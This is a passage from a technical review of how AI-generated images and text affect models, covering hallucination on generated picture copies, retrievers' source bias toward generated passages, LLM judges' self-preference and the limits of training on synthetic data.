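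Still, MiniGPT-4's loss of 22.6 points on these questions is probably a real effect of the pictures on that model, and not only a result of wrong labels. All the models received the same copies. If these had often contained the objects that AMBER's key lists as absent, Qwen-VL would also have answered "yes" more often, but it answered "yes" less often.

A cleaner experiment would replace the copies with photographs that have only been through the generator's encoder and decoder. These would carry the decoder's traces, but the answer key would remain valid. If the models still made more mistakes, the traces would be the likely cause.

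### The projector explanation

Gao and colleagues propose that the problem arises where the picture enters the language model. In the models they tested, an *image encoder* turns the picture into a set of vectors. A *projector* converts these into *image tokens*, the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the question's tokens.

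The simplest projector is a single linear layer. It multiplies each encoder vector v by a matrix W of learned numbers and adds a constant vector b:

token = W · v + b

For a photograph and its generated copy, the constant cancels, and the difference between corresponding tokens is

token_copy − token_photo = W · (v_copy − v_photo)

The projector W can enlarge a difference between two encoder outputs, but it cannot create one. Training on photographs fits W to the ways photographs differ from each other. If a generator's traces shift the encoder's output v in a direction that hardly varies among photographs, training has done little to limit how much W stretches that shift. This is a plausible mechanism for what Gao and colleagues call *token deviation*, the tendency of a copy's tokens to end up far from those of its photograph.

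Some models use more complicated projectors. A *multilayer perceptron* stacks several linear layers with a non-linear function between them. A *Q-former* is a small network with a fixed set of learned query vectors. These vectors collect information from the encoder's output through attention, which computes how much each part of the picture should contribute.

Gao and colleagues tested the idea with two pairs of models:

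- **Q-former on or off.** One version of MiniGPT-4 has a Q-former and the other doesn't. The tokens of photographs and copies were closer together in the version without it, and the gap in hallucinations was smaller.
- **One linear layer or several.** One version of LLaVA has a single linear layer and the other has a multilayer perceptron. The tokens were closer together with several layers, and the hallucination gap was 4.35 points instead of 6.41.

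In both pairs, the model whose tokens deviated less also had the smaller hallucination gap, as the explanation predicts. But the models in each pair differed in their language model as well as their projector. MiniGPT-4 uses Vicuna with the Q-former and LLaMA-2-Chat without it, while LLaVA uses Vicuna with the multi-layer projector and LLaMA-2-Chat with the single-layer one. The models were also trained separately, so "turning off" the Q-former means switching to a different model.

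The choice of language model could matter a lot. He et al. compared vision-language models across seven aspects of their design and found that larger and better-trained language models were less prone to one common kind of hallucination, naming an object because it usually appears in such scenes. Stronger image encoders and higher resolution reduced confusion between similar-looking objects. Isolating the projector's effect would require training two projectors with the same encoder, language model and data.

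*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) offers a rival account of hallucination in general, attributing most errors to the wording of the question and learned associations between objects rather than to limits of the image encoder. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *HII-DPO* that models tend to mention objects typical of a scene even after the researchers remove those objects from the picture.

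This can't explain the gap by itself, because the question and the language model were the same for each photograph and its copy. But the two accounts are compatible. If a copy's tokens carry less usable information about the picture, the language model's answer will depend more on which objects usually go together.

### Image classifiers on generated pictures

An image classifier's errors are easier to count than a vision-language model's because it only has to choose a label for each picture. In the newest comparison, *GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026) tested 17 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". The test pictures covered the same ten classes but came from three generators from late 2025, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512, and were shrunk to the same 32 by 32 pixels. All 17 classifiers were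 less accurate on the generated pictures, by 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points.

Khan and colleagues attribute the greater robustness of some classifiers, particularly those based on transformers, to their design. Exposure to more varied photographs would explain the results at least as well. The classifiers they adapted from ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, mostly lost less than those that came ready-made for CIFAR-10. The ready-made ResNet-50 lost 8.9 points, while ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family adapted from ImageNet, lost 2.1. Likewise, the ready-made DenseNet-169 lost 8.1 points, while DenseNet-201, adapted from ImageNet, lost 1.9.

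The generated pictures differ from CIFAR-10 in more than their origin. The prompts combined 14 settings with various camera angles, and a fifth of the prompts asked for difficulties such as a partly hidden subject. Some labels were also wrong at first. HunyuanImage occasionally produced bulls when the prompt asked for bullfrogs, so Khan and colleagues had to add the scientific name.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) obtained a seemingly opposite result in *ImageNet-D*. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, from prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field". CLIP named the object correctly in 94% to 96% of these pictures, but in only 75% of ImageNet photographs. This is probably partly because generators tend to show the requested object clearly, which classifier-free guidance encourages, while many photographs contain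 several objects or show the labelled one badly. CLIP has also learned from a far broader range of pictures than a CIFAR-10 classifier.

*ImageNet-D* reports a large drop in accuracy on generated pictures, largely because Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that four other models had misclassified. LLaVA scored 49.7% on these pictures, compared with 79.3% on ImageNet. This was no better than guessing, since LLaVA had to choose between the correct label and one wrong one. But when Zhang and colleagues selected ImageNet photographs in the same way, LLaVA scored only 41.4%, and MiniGPT-4 and a version of CLIP also did worse on the selected photographs than on the selected generated pictures. The drop therefore shows that these models do badly on pictures selected for being hard, and is little evidence that generated pictures are a particular problem.

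### Evidence from other vision-language models

Gao and colleagues tested models from 2023, and all the copies came from one generator. No one seems to have repeated the matched comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap persists in them. Several studies provide indirect evidence.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) tested recent models on questions about generated pictures. Most scored around 60%, and they were better at recognising basic objects than at counting them. Models may count just as poorly in photographs, so these scores don't show that the generator caused the errors.

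*HaloQuest* contains both photographs and pictures from online Midjourney and Stable Diffusion galleries. Wang and colleagues report that models' scores on the two kinds correlate at r = 0.97, so models that do well on photographs tend to do well on generated pictures too. This supports using generated pictures to compare models, but it doesn't rule out a gap between scores on the two kinds. The correlation would be 1 even if every model scored exactly ten points lower on generated pictures. The photographs and generated pictures also show different scenes, which could itself affect scores.

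Results for one generator may also hold for others. *VLind-Bench* (2024) uses pictures from DALL·E 3 to test whether models rely on their expectations instead of on the picture. It also tested a second set, made with Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, and found no significant difference in scores, but that set had only 132 pictures, too few to reveal a difference of a few points.

Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *What's in Common?*, introduced Common-O Bench, which tests whether models can identify the objects that two pictures have in common. Its "synthetic" pictures were rendered with Unreal Engine 5.4, a video game engine, rather than made by an image generator. Most models did worse on these pictures than on the benchmark's photographs, but this isn't evidence about generated images and so doesn't support Gao and colleagues. It also doesn't isolate the effect of rendering, because,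 as Ross and colleagues point out, the rendered scenes have stranger backgrounds, such as green marble, and unusual proportions, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) also tests rendered images, but it controls the content better by comparing images of naturally occurring documents with computer renderings of the same text. Models answered questions less accurately from the renderings. On one set of scientific papers, almost all the models did even better with the natural page images than with plain text, which the study attributes to the many real PDF pages in their training data. These results support the idea that models work better on images that resemble their training data, even when the content is the same.

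### Reducing the errors

Training classifiers on generated pictures makes them better at recognising such pictures. After Khan and colleagues trained their classifiers further on generated pictures, all but one scored above 98.5% on new ones from the same generators. But this further training included no photographs, and several classifiers became much worse at recognising them. ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.7% to 52.0%, though ViT-Base/16, one of the transformers, lost no accuracy.

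Training on a mix of photographs and generated pictures seems to improve accuracy on generated pictures without reducing it on photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on ImageNet photographs and generated pictures that other models had classified correctly. Its accuracy rose from 8.6% to 27.9% on *ImageNet-D* and from 55.7% to 56.6% on ImageNet.

*HII-DPO* and *When Prompts Override Vision* both use generated pictures in preference training to reduce hallucinations in vision-language models. *HII-DPO* reports improvements of up to 38% over the best earlier method on standard hallucination tests. Both methods target hallucination in general rather than the gap between photographs and generated pictures, and they could lower the error rates on both kinds of image without changing the gap. Testing whether such training changes the gap would require matched pairs of photographs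 and generated copies, like those of Gao and colleagues, preferably with an answer key that people have checked against the generated copies.

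## Search systems and language models that favour generated text

The vision-language models in the previous section received one picture at a time. A search system compares many items and shows only a few, so a small difference in how it scores generated and human-made items can decide what people and other models read. *Source bias* is a retrieval system's tendency to rank generated items above human-made items with the same meaning.

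### How a neural retriever ranks passages

A *neural retriever* uses an encoder, usually a small language model such as Google's BERT, to turn the query q into a vector h(q) and each passage d into a vector h(d). The score of a passage is the inner product of the two vectors:

s(q, d) = Σ h(q)_i · h(d)_i, summed over all positions i in the vectors.

The software sorts the passages by this score. The passage vectors don't depend on the query, so the software can compute them in advance and search millions of passages quickly.

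Suppose each vector has only three numbers. The first two reflect the topic, and the third reflects how polished the writing is. The query is (2, 1, 0.5), a human passage is (1, 2, 0), and a generated copy of it is (1, 2, 0.4). The human passage scores 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 and the copy scores 2 + 2 + 0.2 = 4.2, so the copy ranks first although both cover the topic equally well. Real vectors often have 768 numbers, and no single number has such a clear meaning.

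Encoders learn their vectors through *contrastive training*. Each example has a query, a passage that answers it (the positive) and other passages that mostly don't (the negatives). Training adjusts the encoder to increase

exp(s(q, d⁺)) / Σ_j exp(s(q, d_j)),

where d⁺ is the positive and the sum covers the positive and all the negatives. In supervised training, the positives are passages that people have marked as relevant. The usual source is MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries and about 8.8 million web passages. Unsupervised retrievers make their own positives from unlabelled text, for example by treating neighbouring sentences as a match.

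### The first findings

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Llama 2 rewrite every passage in two search collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (109,739 Wikipedia passages). Their prompt asked only for a rewrite. They gave each copy the same relevance labels as its original, since the two should have the same meaning.

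On their own, the copies were about as easy to search as the originals. A retriever called ANCE put a relevant passage first for 38.7% of SciFact queries when it searched the originals and for 41.0% when it searched the copies. On NQ320K, the figures were 50.6% for the originals and 49.3% for the copies.

The bias appeared when the originals and their generated copies were in the same collection. Xion and Nejdl (2026) repeated this part of the experiment in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. On SciFact, ANCE ranked a relevant human passage first for 15.3% of queries and a relevant generated passage first for 24.7%. All four retrievers they tested favoured the generated copies on both collections. Dai and colleagues found an even stronger bias in neural *re-rankers*, which reorder a retriever's top results.

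Xu, Hou and colleagues (2023) extended the work to images in *Invisible Relevance Bias* and found that systems for searching images by text tend to rank generated images above real ones. *Generative Ghost* (2025) reports a similar preference for generated videos.

### Measuring the preference

Dai, Liu and colleagues then built Cocktail (2024), a benchmark that pairs human passages with Llama 2 rewrites across many search collections. In *Data, Not Model*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) used 14 of these collections, covering subjects such as medicine, finance and climate claims. Three of them share the same passages and differ only in their queries.

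To measure the preference, they used the Normalized Discounted Source Ratio (NDSR), which is the share of the top k results that come from one source, with higher ranks counting for more. Rank i has the weight

w_i = 1 / log₂(1 + i)

and the ratio for a source c is

NDSR_c@k = (sum of w_i over the ranks that c holds) / (sum of w_i over all k ranks).

ΔNDSR is the human ratio minus the generated ratio. It is −1 if all k results are generated and +1 if all are human.

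For the top five results, the weights are 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431 and 0.387, which add up to 2.949. If generated passages hold ranks 1, 3 and 5, their ratio is 1.887 / 2.949 = 0.64, the human ratio is 0.36, and ΔNDSR is −0.28. A ΔNDSR of −0.10, which is typical of the biased retrievers below, means that generated passages hold 55% of the total weight.

NDSR ignores relevance, so a retriever's accuracy does not directly affect the measure. However, irrelevant human-written passages in the top five also count as a preference for human writing.

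### Three explanations

According to Huang and colleagues, early work attributed source bias to the shared architecture of retrievers and generators, which are both built on pretrained language models. Dai and colleagues argued that generated text has more focused meaning and less noise, so these retrievers can match it to a query more easily.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, argue more specifically that retrievers favour generated text because it is usually more predictable, with a lower perplexity. To separate predictability from meaning, they compared rewrites of the same documents produced at different sampling temperatures.

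Xion and Nejdl tested whether this explanation holds for individual pairs of passages. They attached BERT's word-prediction layer to each retriever's encoder to compute perplexity with the retriever itself. Then they checked how often the passage with the lower perplexity also got the higher relevance score in each pair of human-written and generated passages. Chance would give 50%, but Contriever, a retriever trained without human labels, got 42.2% on SciFact, and a version fine-tuned on MS MARCO got 46.1%.

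These results count against the simple rule that lower perplexity means a higher score. However, the test computed perplexity with a word-prediction layer fitted to BERT's original encoder, which retrieval training had changed, so the perplexities may not measure predictability well. Huang and colleagues instead computed perplexity with a separate language model, Llama 3, and compared it with the scores of five retrievers over about 57.6 million query–document pairs. All five tended to give higher scores to passages with lower perplexity. But this is a correlation across passages with different content, and the more predictable passages may also have been more relevant.

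The third explanation is that the bias comes from the labelled training data. Huang and colleagues defend this explanation, as do Xion and Nejdl.

### Evidence that relevance labels cause the bias

Huang and colleagues compared 13 retrievers from three families. The table shows the number of collections, out of 14, on which each retriever favoured generated passages in its top five.

| Family | Collections with a preference for generated text |
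|---|---|
| Trained mainly on human relevance labels | ANCE 14, TAS-B 14, coCondenser 14, RetroMAE 14, DRAGON 13 |
| General-purpose, trained on several tasks | GTE 13, BGE 7, E5 4, M3E 3, BCE 2 |
| Unsupervised | E5-unsup 8, Contriever 7, SimCSE 1 |

The supervised retrievers favoured generated text in 69 of 70 cases. The unsupervised retrievers were inconsistent, and some had strong preferences, although Huang and colleagues describe the group's preferences as mild or inconsistent. On the MS MARCO collection, SimCSE scored +0.384 and Contriever +0.280, both strongly favouring human text. GTE also fits the classification poorly, because it behaved almost like a supervised retriever. General-purpose models are often trained partly on relevance labels, so this family is not a clean comparison.

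Fine-tuning is a better test because the architecture stays the same. After Huang and colleagues trained Contriever on MS MARCO, its score on that collection fell from +0.280 to +0.012, which means the share of weighted places held by human passages fell from 64% to about half. The trained model favoured generated text on most of the other collections, and its average score over all 14 fell from +0.02 to −0.07. On three collections, though, it had favoured generated text before the training and did so less afterwards.

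Xion and Nejdl found a larger shift for Contriever. Their measure divides the difference between the scores for human and generated text by their average, so positive values again indicate a preference for human text. After Contriever was trained on MS MARCO, its value for the first search result went from +19.9% to −25.5% on SciFact and from +17.7% to −22.6% on NQ320K.

Their other results are weaker evidence. They trained three more retrievers on MS MARCO themselves, and several became much worse at search. One version of AugTriever ranked a relevant passage first for 46% of SciFact queries before the training and for under 10% afterwards. A preference in a retriever that rarely finds the right passage may not carry over to working systems.

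The same network can favour either source depending on its training, so architecture alone can't explain the bias. Perplexity could still contribute, as one of the features a retriever learns from the labels.

### How labels can teach a preference for style

Huang and colleagues explain the effect through *artefacts*, features of a passage's style that don't determine whether it answers the query. Describe a passage by its content M and its style A. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the best possible score under contrastive training is

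s*(q, d) = log [p_pos(M | q) / p_neg(M | q)] + log [p_pos(A | q, M) / p_neg(A | q, M)] + C(q)

Here p_pos and p_neg are the distributions of positives and negatives, and C(q) is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The first term is higher for relevant content, and the second is higher for any style that is more common among positives than among negatives with the same content.

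Suppose 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives are polished, among passages with the same content. The second term is then log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 for a polished passage and log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41 for an unpolished one, so a polished passage scores 0.81 higher than an unpolished one with the same content.

MS MARCO has such a difference in style. Passages that annotators marked as relevant had perplexity 0.21 standard deviations lower than the rest, and very slightly more specific vocabulary. Llama 2's rewrites differed from human passages in the same two ways, with perplexity 0.27 standard deviations lower. Huang and colleagues suggest that the relevant passages often come from the main text of edited pages, while the rest include forum posts and page boilerplate.

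Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in the vectors. They computed the average step from an irrelevant passage to a relevant one, and the average step from a human passage to its generated copy. In most of the collections, the two steps pointed in more similar directions than random vectors would.

This account also helps to answer whether the generated text was simply better. In human writing, polish is a reasonable sign of quality, because someone who edits a page carefully has often also checked its content. A retriever that learned this from MS MARCO learned a rule that works on natural data. A generator can give any text the same polish, correct or not, so the rule becomes less reliable.

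In the matched tests, a passage and its rewrite have nearly the same content, so small differences in style decide which ranks higher. In an ordinary search, most competing passages differ much more in content, so source bias probably changes fewer rankings than it does in these tests.

Length is another possible cause, because most of the rewrites were shorter than the originals and neural retrievers tend to favour short passages. Huang and colleagues used another model, Qwen2.5, to make a second set of rewrites, which were on average 3% to 45% longer than the originals. The bias generally shrank, but the supervised retrievers still favoured the generated version in 64 of 70 cases. The shorter length of the first rewrites therefore seems to explain part of the bias.

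### Conflicting results on Natural Questions

The two groups got opposite results with retrievers trained on labels from Natural Questions, the set of Google queries and Wikipedia passages behind NQ320K. Huang and colleagues tested a public retriever trained only on this data, and it favoured generated text on all 14 collections, with an average ΔNDSR of −0.263. Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on NQ320K, and all four came to favour human text strongly, with Contriever reaching +96.4% on their measure.

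The choice of negatives may explain some of this. Many supervised retrievers learn from *hard negatives*, passages that an existing search system ranks highly for the query although nobody marked them as relevant. These come from the whole collection, including its messier parts. Another method, which needs less computation, uses *in-batch negatives*, which are the positives of other queries. Annotators chose these passages too, so they differ little in style from the query's own positives. Xion and Nejdl describe a standard contrastive setup and mention no hard negatives. If Huang and colleagues are right, that training would have done little to make the retrievers prefer generated text.

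The models probably came to prefer human text so strongly because Xion and Nejdl tested them on the collection they were trained on, where they may have learned the wording of the human originals. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on the generated versions instead, its score fell from +96.4% to −49.7%. This suggests that at least some of what both groups call source bias is a preference for text like the positive examples in the training set, whoever wrote them.

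Huang and colleagues' conclusion is more cautious than their title, *Data, Not Model*. They call relevance labels a plausible contributor to source bias but not its only cause.

### Two ways to reduce the bias, and the cost

If style differences between positives and negatives cause the bias, removing those differences should reduce it. Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers on MS MARCO with three kinds of negatives. NDCG@5 measures how close to the top a retriever ranks the relevant passages, and higher is better. Both columns are averages over the 14 collections.

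| Negatives | ΔNDSR@5 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch only | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| In-batch plus one hard negative | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| One hard negative only | −0.109 | 0.487 |

In-batch negatives removed about three-quarters of the standard mix's average bias and reduced accuracy by about 4%. The drop in accuracy varied between collections. Accuracy stayed at 0.629 on MS MARCO itself but fell from 0.418 to 0.350 on a collection of arguments.

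Hard negatives also make the training task more difficult, which might have caused the bias. To test this, Huang and colleagues searched for each query's hard negatives only among passages that annotators had marked as relevant to other queries. The average bias was again −0.023, with an accuracy of 0.478. So the bias depends mainly on where the negatives come from. This result is the strongest evidence for the artefact account.

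Their other remedy works on a finished retriever. It estimates the average direction n from human passages to their generated copies and removes that direction from every passage vector v:

v′ = v − (v · n) n

In the three-number example at the start of this section, n is (0, 0, 1). Removing it sets the third number to zero, and both passages score 4.

Huang and colleagues estimated the direction n from about 1,100 pairs, leaving out the collection they would test. Correcting for this direction shrank ANCE's average bias from −0.106 to −0.014, but DRAGON kept about two-thirds of its bias. The same correction, estimated from Llama 2's text, also reduced the bias towards passages written by Qwen3-32B in 23 of 25 cases, so the direction isn't specific to one generator.

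They report the effect on accuracy only for the first remedy. The projection probably lowers accuracy too, because the direction it removes partly overlaps with the one that separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

Dai and colleagues had proposed a different fix, which penalises the retriever during training whenever it favours the generated copy. Developers can adjust the penalty's strength, but they need generated copies of the training passages to use this method.

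### Search by matching words

Many search systems still rank passages partly or entirely by the words they share with the query. BM25, the best-known method of this kind, gives more weight to rare words and uses no neural network. Earlier studies found that such *term-based* systems favoured human text, unlike most neural retrievers, which favour generated text.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, tested BM25 and three other term-based methods on eight collections, using Llama 3 to rewrite the passages and GPT-4 to rephrase the queries. The methods favoured human passages when the queries were written by people, but tended to favour generated passages when the queries came from GPT-4. This is because they favour whichever passages use words in proportions most like the query's, and have no built-in preference for either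 source.

The study also shows how those proportions differ. In most languages, the frequency of a word falls with its rank r roughly as 1 / r^α, so a larger α means that the most common words in a range make up more of the use. Among the 2,000 most common words, α was 1.06 for human answers in ANTIQUE, a collection of informal questions and answers, and 0.95 for Llama 3's rewrites. Beyond the first 2,000 words, α was 1.65 for the human answers and 1.85 for the rewrites. So Llama 3 used common words more evenly, but its use of rare words fell off faster, which resembles the missing tails of generated data in general.

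The finding matters because chatbots that search the web often write the query themselves. BM25 ranks human-written pages slightly higher when a person types the question, but it may rank generated pages higher when a chatbot rephrases the question first. Better text can't explain such a reversal, because only the query changes.

### When the passage reaches a language model

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software puts the top search results in a language model's prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. Generated passages can therefore gain an advantage twice, first in the search ranking and then in how much they influence the model's answer.

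In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 two passages for each question, one retrieved and one generated by a language model. The passages led to different answers, only one of which was correct. The models tended to follow the generated passage, even when it led to the wrong answer.

The generated passages weren't more accurate in those cases, but they resembled the question more closely than the retrieved passages did, because a model had written each one to answer that exact question. Retrieval software also cuts pages into pieces, which can remove the context that makes a passage convincing. Tan and colleagues identify both factors as causes of the preference for generated passages. A human expert's paragraph written for the same question might have had much the same advantage, so the experiment shows that the preference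 is harmful but not that AI authorship itself causes it.

In *AI–AI Bias*, published in PNAS, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general preference. They asked language models to choose between two items, such as products, scientific papers or films. A person had described one item and a language model had described the other. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models, consistently tended to choose the item with the generated description.

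Laurito and colleagues also asked people to choose between descriptions, to check whether the generated ones were better. People picked the generated versions less often than the models did, especially for products, so quality as people judge it doesn't explain the whole preference. But the participants were a small group of research assistants, whose tastes may differ from those of ordinary shoppers or specialist reviewers. The gap between models and people also doesn't prove that the models responded to the text's origin. They may favour features such as completeness or a confident tone in any text, and generated descriptions may have more of these features.

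Either way, if a shopping assistant chooses products by their descriptions, sellers who use a language model to write theirs would gain an advantage over those who don't, even if the products are identical.

### Models that judge their own writing

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, because human grading is slow and expensive. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good text from others. *Perplexity Trap* mentions three related biases that other researchers have described in such judges: self-enhancement, likelihood and familiarity bias.

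Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked models to compare news summaries written by people and by several language models. GPT-4 and Llama 2 picked out their own summaries more often than chance and tended to rate them higher. The researchers then fine-tuned models to recognise their own writing better or worse, and found that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

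This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference, but a summary has no answer key, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's high rating of its own work is justified. Even a perfect judge with no bias may choose its own answers most of the time. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and its rival 60%, and their errors are independent. The model alone is right on 32% of questions and the rival alone on 12%. When exactly one of them is right, a perfect judge would choose the model's answer 73% of the time.

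In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models acting as judges prefer their own answers because those answers are better. They used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, factual questions and code. Much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified, because their answers were more often correct. But when a strong model's own answer was wrong, it was especially likely to choose that answer anyway. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this harmful preference.

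Some self-preference may have causes other than self-recognition. A model that has learned a false claim will use it both when answering and when grading. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that the judges they tested rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, so self-preference could partly be a preference for predictable text. This would link self-preference to the perplexity explanation of source bias, although the evidence from judges doesn't establish what happens in retrievers.

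### Feedback loops

These preferences could reinforce themselves. If search systems favour generated text, people and chatbots will read more of it and use it to write new pages. Those pages then enter the same collection and compete with human text. Unlike the loops caused by retraining generators on their own output, this feedback loop can continue without anyone changing a model.

The effect could build up over time. Suppose half of a collection is generated and the retriever gives generated passages 55% of the weighted places, as a ΔNDSR of −0.10 implies. This multiplies the odds of seeing generated text by 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.22. If each new version of the collection had the same mix as the previous version's search results, the odds would grow by this factor every round, and the collection would be 88% generated after ten rounds. That assumption is extreme, because people keep writing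 and old pages remain. With a steady supply of human text, the generated share would level off.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran a more detailed simulation in *Spiral of Silence*. Language models answered questions using retrieved passages, and the simulation added their answers to the collection for the next round. Generated text increasingly displaced human text from the top search results. How quickly this happens depends on the set-up, particularly on how much generated text each round adds relative to the existing human text.

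*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) measured how generated pages in a collection affect search results. When 67% of the candidate pages were generated in the style of pages designed to rank well in search engines, over 80% of the results were generated. Answer accuracy stayed about the same, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the change. Because the generated pages were written to rank well, it is hard to tell how much of their advantage came from source bias and how much from matching the queries better. In a second test with deliberately misleading pages, rankers based on language models filtered out more of the harmful content than BM25 did, so a system that favours generated text may still reject some of it.

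Retrievers could also become more biased over time if developers train them on generated passages. Xion and Nejdl tested one round of such training, using generated versions of SciFact or NQ320K, and their four retrievers then favoured generated text in seven of eight cases. Xion and Nejdl warn that repeated training could create a feedback loop, but they did not test this.

All of these findings come from experiments or simulations, and observations of real search engines so far suggest the opposite. In 2025, Graphite estimated that AI-generated articles made up about half of new articles but only about 14% of the articles in Google's search results. Neural retrievers could still have source bias, because other factors could explain the low share. Many of the articles in Google's results are older than ChatGPT. Google also uses links, site reputation and spam filters, and AI text is most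 common on sites that few important sites link to. A company's internal search system, or a chatbot that searches a folder of documents, often has none of these signals, so source bias could have a larger effect there.

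## Training once on generated data and applying the model to natural data

Generated pages that rank well in search can also end up in training data. In the simplest synthetic-to-natural case, people use a generator that learned from natural data to train a new model in a single round, then apply the new model to natural data.

### The error that more data can't remove

Let p be the distribution of natural examples, each a pair of an input and its correct output, and let q be the distribution of the generator's examples. A model trained on samples from q can make errors on natural data for two reasons. First, the model learns q imperfectly because it is trained on a finite number of samples. This *sampling error* shrinks as the developer generates more data. Second, q differs from p, and generating more data does not reduce this difference.

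If a model's error on each example lies between 0 and 1, then

|average error under p − average error under q| ≤ ½ Σ |p(x, y) − q(x, y)|, summed over all pairs.

The right-hand side is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. It depends on the generator and the natural data, but not on the size of the training set.

For example, suppose a developer trains a model on n generated pictures to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Most melanomas are dark, but some have little pigment and look pink. Suppose that 5% of real melanomas are pink and that the generator never produces a pink one. The model might then miss 80% of the pink ones whatever n is, while the share of dark ones it misses would fall as 3/√n.

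| Generated training pictures | Missed among generated melanomas | Missed among real melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 13.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The last column can't fall below 4%, which is 80% of the 5% of cases that are pink. A developer who tested the model only on new generated pictures would think it was almost perfect.

A generator can also produce pictures that don't match their labels. ImageNet has a class called "papillon", a breed of toy spaniel. When Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022), in *Fake it till you make it*, gave Stable Diffusion only this class name, it drew butterflies, because "papillon" is French for butterfly. A classifier trained on these pictures learns the wrong meaning of the label, and generating more pictures from the same prompt would not correct it.

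### Replacing photographs with generated pictures

The early experiments on images used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022, so their exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest. In *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022) simulated accidental contamination by replacing 20%, 40% or 80% of the ImageNet training photographs with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts such as "A photo of African elephant". They then trained classifiers from scratch and tested them on real ImageNet photographs.

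Replacing ImageNet training photographs with any other pictures might lower the score, because the test photographs come from ImageNet. As a control, Hataya and colleagues replaced the same shares of the training photographs with web images found by searching Google and Flickr for the class names. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50.

| Share of ImageNet replaced | With generated pictures | With other web images |
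|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| 40% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| 80% | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| All | 15.7% | 61.3% |

When 80% of the ImageNet photographs were replaced, the model lost 10.4 points with generated pictures and 7.4 with other web images, the control. Most of the loss therefore came from having fewer ImageNet photographs. The two kinds of replacement had very different effects only when no ImageNet photographs remained, and keeping even a fifth of the photographs prevented most of the damage.

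Hataya and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures did worse because they were less varied. They measured *recall*, roughly the share of real test photographs that resemble at least one picture in the training set. It was 0.79 for ImageNet's own training photographs and 0.34 for the generated pictures. More elaborate prompts, with at least 200 variations per class, raised recall only from 0.34 to 0.45 and accuracy from 15.7% to 18.6%.

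Training an image generator on the mixed data gives the clearest evidence that the generated pictures themselves narrowed what a model learned. With 80% generated pictures, the new generator's recall was 0.49. With only the remaining 20%, all photographs, recall was 0.65. The generated pictures made the output look more typical but cover less of what photographs show.

Whether generated pictures help depends on how much natural data the developer already has. ResNet-50 reached 44.7% accuracy when trained on only 5% of ImageNet, and replacing the missing 95% with generated pictures raised this to 52.1%. Adding generated pictures to the complete ImageNet did not help. A captioning model already trained on many other pictures did worse with the generated ones, even when it had only 5% of the photographs.

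### Better prompts and more pictures

Sariyildiz and colleagues wanted to replace ImageNet with generated pictures, so they tried to improve those pictures. On a subset of 100 classes, a classifier trained on real photographs reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 43.1% for one trained on pictures generated from class names alone. Adding a dictionary definition to each prompt solved the butterfly problem and raised the second classifier's accuracy to 47.9%.

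Lowering the guidance scale, which makes unusual pictures more common, helped much more. People prefer a scale of 7.5 when they want one good picture. Reducing it to 2 for the training data raised accuracy to 64.8%, although individual pictures looked slightly worse.

Sariyildiz and colleagues then generated more pictures with the same settings. Ten times as many raised accuracy to 72.4%, but fifty times as many raised it only to 73.3%, still 14 points below the accuracy from training on real photographs. The melanoma example follows the same pattern, with extra samples soon ceasing to help because the remaining error comes from the generator. The classifier's limited size may also have restricted the gains here.

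Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, studied this more systematically with Stable Diffusion and two Google generators, Imagen and Muse. Between 125,000 and 4 million training pictures, the classifier's loss on real photographs followed a power law,

L ∝ 1 / D^k

where D is the number of pictures and k measures how quickly more data help. Even with the best prompts and guidance, k was lower for generated pictures than for photographs. Beyond about 4 million pictures, the improvement slowed. Fan and colleagues suspect that their classifier was too small, and a larger one did extend the trend to about 8 million.

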